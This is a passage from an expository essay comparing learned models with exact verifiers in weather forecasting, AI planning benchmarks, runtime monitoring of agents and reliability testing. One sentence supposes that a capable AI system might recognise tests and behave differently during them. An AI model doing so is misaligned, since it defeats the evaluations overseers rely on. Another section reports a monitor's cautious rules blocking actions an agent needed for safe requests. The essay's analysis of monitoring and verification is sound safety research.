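where 39 is the mean of the four temperatures and 5 is their variance. The best forecast by this measure is 39 °C, so a model trained this way would never predict a record, even though the chance of one is 25%. A simulation that produced one of the four temperatures at random would predict records at the right frequency, but its expected squared error would be 10, twice as large.

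Selecting only extreme days also makes a good forecast of the mean look worse as the temperature cutoff rises. On days that reach at least 40 °C, the forecast of 39 °C is 2 degrees too low on average, and on days that reach 42 °C it is 3 degrees too low. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a second reply from October, points out that even an ideal forecast of the mean would show this pattern. Errors that grow with the size of the record are therefore not enough to show that a model cannot extrapolate.

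This argument does not explain everything Zhang et al. found. On days that reach 42 °C, the random simulation's forecasts would also average 39 °C, so they would be just as far below the truth. If HRES has smaller errors on record-breaking days, it must have some other advantage, such as more information about those days or a tendency to forecast higher temperatures. The result also depends on which data are used as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on temperature records when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against HRES's starting conditions. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either dataset.

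### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

A fairer test compares *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They used temperature forecasts over land for 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead. They also included a version of the physics-based ensemble with a statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019, since weather services usually correct raw forecasts.

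| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |

The first column of results shows how often a record was hotter than any forecast in the ensemble. An ensemble could score well on this by always including one implausibly hot forecast. The *Brier score* prevents this by measuring, over all days, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). The corrected physics-based ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it predicted too many, so its Brier score improved less.

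The results depend partly on which temperatures are treated as true. Wessel and colleagues mainly checked forecasts against the European Centre's starting conditions, on which the AI models had been fine-tuned. These contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some forecast times.

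Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the main result but showed a smaller difference. The physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63% of station records entirely, compared with 50% to 52% for the AI ensembles. This test is more independent of the models, although ERA5 and the starting conditions both use some station data.

The reply covers one year and one kind of extreme. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place and hour to hour, which may make it easier to learn than rainfall or tropical cyclones. The European Centre has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since 2022.

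Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year, on a coarser grid. Measured against ERA5, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble for heat and cold records. In two-day forecasts, their advantage for heat grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes beyond it. For wind, the smallest model, GenCast-mini, did worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout, and two of the others lost their advantage for the most extreme winds in longer-range forecasts.

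Much of the AI models' advantage for extreme heat came from fewer false alarms. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 cases of it, counting each grid cell and time separately. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's, although its score over all cases was 61% better. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but these results are weak evidence that the AI models predict the most extreme heat well when it happens.

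### When a learned simulator can beat the original

The ACAS Xu networks learned only from the table, so training pushed them towards its answers, including its mistakes. They could improve on it only by accident, mostly by smoothing the steps between grid points. The weather models learned from data that include real measurements, which lets them correct errors that a physics-based model makes repeatedly. Learned game models, such as MuZero's, also learn from what happens in play. A simple formula fitted to past forecasts greatly reduced the share of records that the physics-based ensemble missed, which suggests that some of the gain in weather forecasting came from fixing repeated errors.

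A record-breaking event can also be a familiar input. A temperature of 40 °C was unprecedented in London in July 2022, but the data for a model trained on the whole world included many days that hot in other places. Conversely, Van Velthoven and colleagues note that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record. Retraining a model with the extreme events removed from its data would test extrapolation more directly, and Wessel and colleagues suggest experiments of this kind.

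Learned simulators are less accurate where the right answer changes abruptly. The ACAS Xu networks were much more accurate in the large regions that need no turn than at the boundaries between different turns, and the jump at 180 degrees may have caused a collision. Developers can sometimes remove such a jump and handle it with an exact rule, as Julian et al. did with the penalty in the scores.

Learned simulators are also riskier when their outputs determine their next inputs. A bad temperature forecast does not change the weather, so records from past years remain a reasonable test. But when a network gives an aircraft a bad turn, it must then advise from the new position, and a series of such turns can lead to situations that are rare in any test set. Bak and Tran could find these situations by searching backwards from the collisions because a few simple equations describe how the aircraft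 move. Nobody can search the atmosphere this way, but the physics-based ensemble never guaranteed that it would include every record, so replacing it with a more accurate AI ensemble does not lose that guarantee.

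## Planning with the checker's feedback absorbed into the model

A policy trained on a checker's verdicts doesn't contain even an approximate copy of the checker, whereas the collision-avoidance networks do approximate their table. Automated planning is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It is useful for studying what a developer loses by running such a policy without the checker, because an exact checker is available for comparison.

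Researchers usually write planning tasks in a formal language called PDDL. A *domain* file lists the possible actions, each with the conditions that must hold before it (its *preconditions*) and the changes it makes. In a delivery domain, for example, a truck may drive only between connected cities. A task file gives the objects, the starting situation and the goal. A program called VAL checks a plan by applying its actions in order, and rejects the plan if a precondition fails or the goal is not met at the end. Checking a plan this way is fast even when finding one is very hard.

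### What training leaves outside the model

Training on verdicts makes a policy more likely to write plans like those the checker accepted. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, measured this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They first trained it to imitate a conventional planner's solutions in ten domains, after which 52% of its plans were valid. They then had the model write three plans for each task and trained it with rewards based on VAL's verdicts: 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for one that ran but missed the goal, and −0.1 for one that violated a precondition. This raised the share of valid plans to about 80%, where it levelled off.

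About a fifth of the trained model's plans were still invalid. VAL would have rejected all of them, but nothing in the model could stop them from reaching a user. On 500 tasks from two new domains, the model produced no valid plans, while VAL needed only the new domain files to check plans there. Models trained by imitation alone also produced no valid plans, so the reward did not cause the failure. These results come from one small model and two new domains, and larger models do much better.

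A checker's verdict can also convince people who don't trust the policy. Plans can still be checked this way after training, since anyone with the rules can run VAL on them. But a model's answer that no plan exists comes with nothing similar to check, whereas planning programs can produce formal certificates that a task is unsolvable. The model's written reasoning is a poor substitute for such a certificate. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments in which replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not lower a model's performance on a formal task. A model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes reached a right answer through invalid steps.

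An exact checker also applies a changed rule immediately. If a road closes, someone can delete one line from the task file, and VAL will reject every plan that uses the road. A policy's weights stay the same until someone retrains it, but the new rule can be added to its prompt. Belcamino and colleagues' model could learn the rules of the two new domains only from its prompt. It followed them fairly well, and its plans rarely broke a precondition, but the plans failed because they went in circles or wandered without reaching the goal.

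### Keeping the verifier in place

LLM-Modulo keeps an exact checker in the system and uses the language model only to propose plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models could neither plan nor verify plans by themselves but were good sources of ideas. A set of critics examines each proposed plan, and the system returns the plan if they all accept it. Otherwise, a controller combines their objections into a new prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. The system is as sound as its critics, and its completeness depends on whether the model ever proposes a correct plan.

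The early experiments used models that are now far out of date, but they help separate the effect of the verifier's verdict from that of its advice. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. Blocksworld involves stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

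| Problem | One attempt | 15 rounds, told only "wrong" | 15 rounds, told the first error | 15 fresh attempts, no feedback | 25 fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

For the last two columns, the researchers repeated the original question without mentioning earlier attempts, and a sound verifier picked out any correct answer. With 15 attempts, this kept most of the gain from feedback, from about 60% in Blocksworld to all of it in graph colouring. Taking the most common of 15 answers, without a verifier, gave almost no gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from the verifier recognising correct answers. Blocksworld is a partial exception, since feedback naming the first faulty step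 solved 19 more problems than fresh attempts.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the full framework on four kinds of scheduling problem, with up to ten rounds. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3% to 40% in planning trips between cities and from 56% to 83% in scheduling meetings around people's calendars. On a harder travel benchmark it reached only 24%. The guarantee covered only what the critics checked. In one kind of problem, the goal was to meet as many friends as possible. Apart from a format check, the only critic tested whether each meeting was feasible, so it could accept a plan that left out friends for no reason.

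### Reasoning models as absorbed verifiers

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, soon did much better at planning without an external verifier. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) explain this as the model gradually absorbing a verifier's signal. They call training on a verifier's verdicts "train time LLM-Modulo", because the verifier again selects among the model's proposals. Each round of training helps the model solve longer problems in fewer attempts, and developers can transfer the gains to other models by training them on its verified solutions. They relate the process to a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence means shifting the test part of generate-and-test into the generator.

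This requires a starting model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise the verifier has no correct solution to select. Belcamino and colleagues began with imitation because their untrained model earned almost no rewards.

On 600 Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 solved about 35% and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview solved 98%. When the names in the problems were disguised, the rates fell to 0.2% and 53%. But o1-preview and similar models still failed on larger problems, and when a problem had no solution, they often gave an impossible plan and a false justification for it. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore regard reasoning models as better generators that still need a verifier. o1 was more accurate as the generator in LLM-Modulo than on its own, and the system returned only plans that had passed the verifier's check.

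The account explains why training on checkable problems helps and why it gives no guarantee. Its claim that training turns reasoning into a form of retrieval is more disputed. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) had already argued that fine-tuning a model on planning problems only converts planning into approximate retrieval from memory. If so, the gains should shrink quickly when problems become much larger or less familiar. Belcamino and colleagues' small model fits that prediction, but the strongest recent models do not fit it well.

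### Frontier models against classical planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) provides the best evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, while earlier tests of language models had used Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks and solutions of up to 16 steps. The models received the PDDL files and two worked examples from other domains, but no tools. VAL checked every plan.

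They compared the models with LAMA, a standard planning program, and with DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the competition. Each program had 30 minutes per task. They also made a disguised version of every task by replacing all the names of actions, objects and relations with random strings, which makes no difference to a planning program.

| Planner or model | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
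|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more standard tasks than any of the planning programs, and it solved only 14 fewer, or 6%, when the names were disguised. The models produced several valid plans of over 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps by GPT-5. They did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Rovers, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 standard tasks and LAMA solved 34.

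Recognising disguised domains cannot explain most of Gemini's success. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised a domain from its structure, so it might have been recalling similar problems from training, but this happened in only four of the eight domains. After disguise, it solved seven fewer tasks in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is therefore out of date, at least for tasks where any valid plan will do, but there is still good reason to keep a verifier. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the standard tasks, and VAL determined which of its plans were valid. A planning program that fails returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a wrong one. The models also used far more computing power than the planning programs, which typically solved tasks in seconds on one processor core.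 DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. Running VAL adds almost no computing to what the models already use.

The disguised tasks also test whether a model can follow rules it has only just read. The names mean nothing, so the model can learn what each action does only from the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrote valid plans for 64% of the tasks, so a developer can often change a capable model's behaviour without retraining it. But the model may overlook a new rule in any given plan, while an exact checker applies it to every plan. A harder test would keep a familiar name and change its rule, for instance by letting each truck carry only one package. The prompt would then conflict with habits from training, which random names are less likely to trigger.

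### When the goal is out of reach

Later studies in 2026 found that many models still plan poorly, though most of these studies did not test the strongest models. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tested models on long tasks that require choosing from a large collection of software tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77% of the tasks, while most other models stayed below 60%.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave models 50 tasks described in ordinary language and used hidden PDDL files to check the results. When models wrote a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks. In a second test, models acted one step at a time, and any action that broke a precondition ended the attempt. The best success rate was only 40%, although this test should be no harder given enough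 steps, because a model could read the task, write a full plan and then carry it out. The models mostly acted without first looking at the current situation, and most failures came from broken preconditions.

Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. The models included the old and inexpensive Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so these rates do not show what the best current models can do. But the weakness may have a more general cause. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 planning questions. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly improved answers about whether a goal could be reached.

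Training on a checker's verdicts may do little to correct this. VAL checks whether a plan is valid, and an unsolvable task has no valid plan. Belcamino and colleagues ensured that all their training tasks had solutions, so their model could never be rewarded for answering that no plan existed. A developer could add unsolvable tasks and reward the model for identifying them, but would need another program to prove that they have no solution.

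### How errors add up in long plans

A plan is invalid if even one of its steps is, so a low error rate per step can still spoil most long plans. If each step is right with probability r, independently of the others, then a plan of n steps is valid with probability

rⁿ.

If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a 200-step plan is valid about 82% of the time, and one as long as GPT-5's 1,729-step plan is valid 18% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure for 200 steps falls to about 13%. To get 99% of 200-step plans right, a model could make only about one error in 20,000 steps.

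Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A long plan often repeats a simple procedure, such as taking a lift to each passenger in turn, and a model that has found the right procedure may apply it hundreds of times without a mistake. Suppose a model has a perfect procedure for half its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong in the other half. Its average reliability is 99% per step, and it completes about 51% of 200-step plans. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, the same average would give about 13%. Average reliability per step therefore doesn't reliably predict success on long plans unless one also knows how the errors are distributed.

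Repairing errors can matter even more. If a model gets 1% of its steps wrong but detects and corrects 90% of these errors before it finishes the plan, only 0.1% of steps remain wrong. The chance of a valid 200-step plan rises from 13% to 82%. An exact checker, a test or the model's review of its own work can reveal the errors. False alarms reduce the benefit. If the model also flags 5% of its correct steps and introduces errors into 2% of those, the remaining error rate doubles to about 0.2%, and the chance of a valid plan falls to 67%.

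An agent that acts as it goes can sometimes recover after an error has taken effect. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, describe this with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent on track goes off track with probability δ, and an agent off track recovers with probability γ. Over a long task, the probability of being on track settles where moves in the two directions balance, at

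γ / (γ + δ).

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the agent is on track 91% of the time, however long the task is. If γ is zero, that share falls towards zero as the task continues. If a monitor raises no false alarms, detects 90% of off-track states and gives feedback that fixes 80% of those it detects, the chance of recovery per step rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. The second term is the agent's original 10% chance of recovering, applied to the states the monitor misses. The agent is then on track about 99% of the time.

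These figures apply only to errors that can be undone. An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot recover by noticing its mistake, so the check has to come before the action. Even an exact check of every action may not be enough. A truck with fuel for one trip can validly drive to the wrong city, and then no plan can reach the goal. To prevent this, a checker has to determine whether the goal can still be reached after each action, which can be as hard as planning.

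### Monitoring a model while it works

Bhat and colleagues built interwhen, a monitor that checks a model's work before it is finished. At regular intervals, a separate copy of the run extracts the facts that the checking programs need, such as the moves made so far in a maze, while the model continues writing. If a check fails, the system discards everything written since that check began and restarts from there with an explanation of the error. After five failed corrections, it returns no answer. When an agent is about to change something outside the model, such as a customer's account, the system holds the action until the check is complete. This restores the checker's ability to reject the model's output, which training cannot build into the policy.

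Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the programs in advance by translating each rule in the written policies into code once, and different models could then use the same checks. The table shows success rates for customer-service tasks in τ²-bench's telecom section and for VitaBench, a harder benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Checks used | Without monitor | With monitor | Tokens used, compared with no monitor |
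|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, Qwen3-30B | Written policy | 32.2% | 42.1% | 117% |
| Telecom, Qwen3-30B | Policy, plus rules from past runs | 32.2% | 71.1% | 97% |
| Telecom, Qwen3-30B | All of these, plus checks based on each request | 32.2% | 87.7% | 97% |
| Telecom, GPT-5.4 Mini | All of these | 71.5% | 94.7% | not reported |
| Telecom with a simulated customer, GPT-5.4 Mini | All of these | 44.5% | 59.4% | not reported |
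| VitaBench, GPT-5.4 | All of these | 55.0% | 57.7% | not reported |

The best result for Qwen3-30B used slightly fewer tokens than running the model alone, probably because early corrections kept it from pursuing mistakes. But most of that result's gain came from checks that were not in the written policy. Bhat and colleagues added some after studying earlier runs, and a small language model listed the actions each request seemed to require. In one case, the policy allowed adding up to 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark counted only exactly 2 GB as correct, so a monitor that enforced the policy perfectly would have accepted an amount the benchmark counted as wrong. The gain on VitaBench with GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, was less than three percentage points.

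Checking during the work can also be more effective than checking only the final answer. With the same checking programs and up to four attempts, interwhen solved 98% of maze problems, compared with 89% when the programs checked only finished answers. On Game of 24, the two methods had similar accuracy (97% and 96%), but interwhen used 62% as many tokens as the model alone, while checking finished answers used 116%. Feedback seems to matter more here than in most of the GPT-4 experiments. In the mazes, it raised the chance of a correct answer by 33 percentage points, and most of the improvement came after the first correction.

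Bhat and colleagues also had an AI system write the checks in Lean, with proofs that each one matched a formal version of its rule. People then had to review only the formal rules. These checks achieved 83.8% on the telecom tasks, close to the 87.7% for human-validated Python checks. The proofs don't cover the language model that extracts the facts, which could misread the work and give a sound check the wrong input. In their tests, this happened in 0.04% of maze states and none of 14,600 tool calls.

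Vague rules caused more trouble. On AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid harmful actions, the monitor raised Qwen3-30B's safety score from 49% to 72%, using 32% more tokens. One of its rules prohibited tool calls before the agent had the necessary information, but didn't define "necessary". The checking programs used cautious interpretations of such rules and blocked some actions the agent needed for safe requests, which made it less helpful on tasks it could have completed.

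## Are learned checks weakest where new, high-stakes plans need guarantees?

The evidence on learned checkers suggests a general argument against relying on them for important new plans:

1. New plans lie far from a model's training data.
2. Learned checkers make more errors far from their training data.
3. When the stakes are high, people need a limit on the worst case, and a good average is not enough.
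4. Therefore, competence held in a model's weights is least dependable where it matters most.

The conclusion applies to a learned checker that judges plans and to a policy that writes them without a checker. It concerns only plans that are both new and high-stakes, and many high-stakes plans, such as landing an airliner, are routine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that engineers make each new design as similar as possible to ones they already trust.

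### New plans made of familiar steps

Whether a plan is new matters less than whether its correctness depends on something the training data did not cover. Nearly every long plan is new in some sense. A van can visit 20 addresses in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so a given route has probably never appeared in any training data. Yet the strongest models have written valid plans with hundreds of steps, and disguising the names in the tasks barely affected their performance.

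In mathematics, a proof is valid if each step follows from earlier ones, so a model that has learned which steps are valid can judge a proof unlike any it has seen. Plans in the physical world are harder to check, because two steps that are safe separately can be dangerous together. A hospital can disconnect from the power grid while its backup generator is running, or take the generator apart while the grid is connected, but it cannot safely do both at once. With 1,000 kinds of step, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Training data could cover every kind of step thoroughly and still leave out most of these combinations.

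The mathematical proofs that AI models found in 2026 show how far familiar steps can lead. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic released a proof of a 1979 conjecture called VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, and OpenAI released its own a few hours later. The conjecture concerns the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which is calculated like the determinant but without the minus signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants efficiently, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

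In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases. One uses an argument about the rank of matrices, and the other uses diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from everything on a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book", but the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur thinks the work went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques, according to 张 (2026) in the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

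The proofs are therefore strong evidence that a model can be right about something new, but much weaker evidence of how often it is right. A model that found a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000 could still settle a famous problem, because Lean would reject the other 999. Both companies published Lean versions of their VP ≠ VNP proofs. 张 reports that no mathematician had checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand when it appeared, so confidence in it came mainly from Lean. Aaronson considers this a higher level of certainty than journals normally demand.

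A Lean proof also convinces outsiders, so the companies' use of Lean does not prove that they distrusted their models. In September OpenAI described its Navier–Stokes result on a press call before publishing the proof. The Next Web contrasted this with work on related problems by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had posted Lean files that anyone could check. Human checking can take much longer. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Moshkovitz, an expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, spent weeks studying OpenAI's proof of it with several colleagues and an AI model. Exact checking has become easier to arrange because AI can now write the Lean code, as Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September.

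### Unknown error rates on unfamiliar plans

Learned checkers often do worse on unfamiliar inputs. One verifier that did well on science questions fell to near chance on a harder exam. But some AI weather ensembles have forecast record heat better than a physics-based one. To predict how much worse a checker will do on a new plan, a developer would need to measure how different the plan is from earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software engineers had no such measure. Engineers could not say, for example, how much experience with an automatic landing system should count towards confidence in a system that controls an aircraft's whole flight.

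The main difficulty is therefore that nobody knows the error rate on new plans, even if it is low. Suppose 99% of the bad plans a checker sees are of familiar kinds, and it accepts 0.1% of those. It might accept anywhere from none to all of the unfamiliar 1%, so its overall false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.099% to 1.099%. Either rate may look acceptable. If all the high-stakes plans are unfamiliar, the overall rate gives almost no information about them.

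A learned checker can still find real errors in new work. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, used the model Claude Opus 4.8 on an open problem in economic theory, a field where researchers do not yet routinely use proof checkers. The task was to design incentives that would discourage manipulation of university grades. Koren compared three methods:

- One model wrote a careful proof in a single pass.
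- One model proposed results and a second, from another company, tried to refute them.
- A team of agents divided up the work, and a reviewer had to approve each result.

The pair of models caught three of its own false claims, including one that the proposed payments would balance. The team's reviewer rejected an entire part of the project. The single pass produced the most polished document, but nothing outside the model had checked it. The learned checks clearly improved the work, but Koren warns that the mathematics remains unverified, and nobody knows how many errors the checks missed. The comparison also covered only one problem and one set of models.

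### How much testing can establish

A developer can estimate an unknown failure rate by testing the system on plans like those it will face. Suppose it handles n independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test per minute |
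|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Above 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
| Above 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

A single failure during the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Some safety standards require rates near the bottom of this table. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for civil airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

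Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that if software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would have to wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

The problem remains even when testers find and fix faults, because the common faults appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a long period without failures after each repair. The same concern applies to retraining a network.

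Past success also supports only modest predictions. If an observer starts with no information about a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the probability of another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer with other strong evidence, such as a well-tested theory of how the system works, could justifiably be more confident.

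These estimates assume that the system will be used in conditions like those of the tests. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably has fewer than three failures per million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that this bound may no longer hold if people start driving more aggressively around self-driving cars. A capable AI system might also recognise tests and behave differently during them, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

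Testing can sometimes establish a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli found that, if each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days when a system receives one input a month instead of ten a second. For a system that makes one critical plan a month, testers would also have to find out whether each test plan is correct. If an exact checker can do that in a tenth of a second, the developer can use it on the real plans. If people have to do it, they may need to judge millions of test plans. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but acknowledges that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

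High stakes do not always require such low failure rates, either. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons make mistakes too. If surgeons make a serious error in one operation out of 100, and a robot has completed 3,000 similar operations without one, its error rate is probably below one in 1,000. Patients would be safer with the robot, so refusing to use it without a guarantee would do more harm than good.

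A good average is a reasonable standard when failures are separate and limited, as in surgery. It is much less reasonable for decisions that could cause a disaster too large to recover from, such as releasing a self-spreading engineered organism. Requiring a limit on the worst case is most persuasive for these decisions, but someone still has to find a way to provide one.

### Exact checks for plans in the open world

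An exact checker needs a written specification, and most plans for the open world lack a complete one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods called *Guaranteed Safe AI* to address this. In these methods, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification under the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

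They compare the potential benefit to progress in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. An engineer with such a theory doesn't need to build and test thousands of copies of a new bridge to predict whether it will stand.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible models by how much safety they could provide. A learned simulator that nobody can interpret ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. If the world model is a learned simulator, even a verifier that makes no mistakes could approve a dangerous plan because the simulator wrongly predicted that it was safe.

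Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon build good enough models for the most serious threats from AI. For example, engineers proved that the software on a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but their proof did not cover the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and software accounted for roughly 20% of the risk, so eliminating every software failure would have lowered the overall failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

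Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting from first principles whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body's initial state. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also considers such modelling far beyond current science.

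One commenter on Dickson's post objected that supporters of formal verification had proposed narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That specification would be much easier to write, because a program could compare each requested sequence with a fixed list. But the machine could still make a dangerous sequence not on the list. Dickson also notes that a user would have to confirm that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes.

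Dalrymple and colleagues address the world's complexity by including uncertainty in the model. For human behaviour, they suggest checking that a plan is safe for every action in a wide set, without predicting which one a person will choose. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. If pedestrians move no faster than 3 metres per second, the car can avoid hitting anyone by braking whenever a person is within 6 metres of the stretch of road it needs for stopping.

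This proof would not cover a pedestrian who ran at 5 metres per second and could travel 10 metres in that time. The designers could allow for faster pedestrians, but the car would then have to brake more often. If they assumed that people could appear anywhere at any moment, no moving car could be proved safe. Allowing for uncertainty makes the guarantee more realistic, but it also prevents some useful plans from passing.

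Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for errors in the world model itself. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Small risks add up over many steps. With ε = 0.001, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps. Someone still has to justify the value of ε, which may require the same kind of testing that the proof was meant to replace. Proponents of world models reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because other people can challenge a written assumption about pedestrians more easily than one hidden in a network's weights, but the written assumption may still be false.

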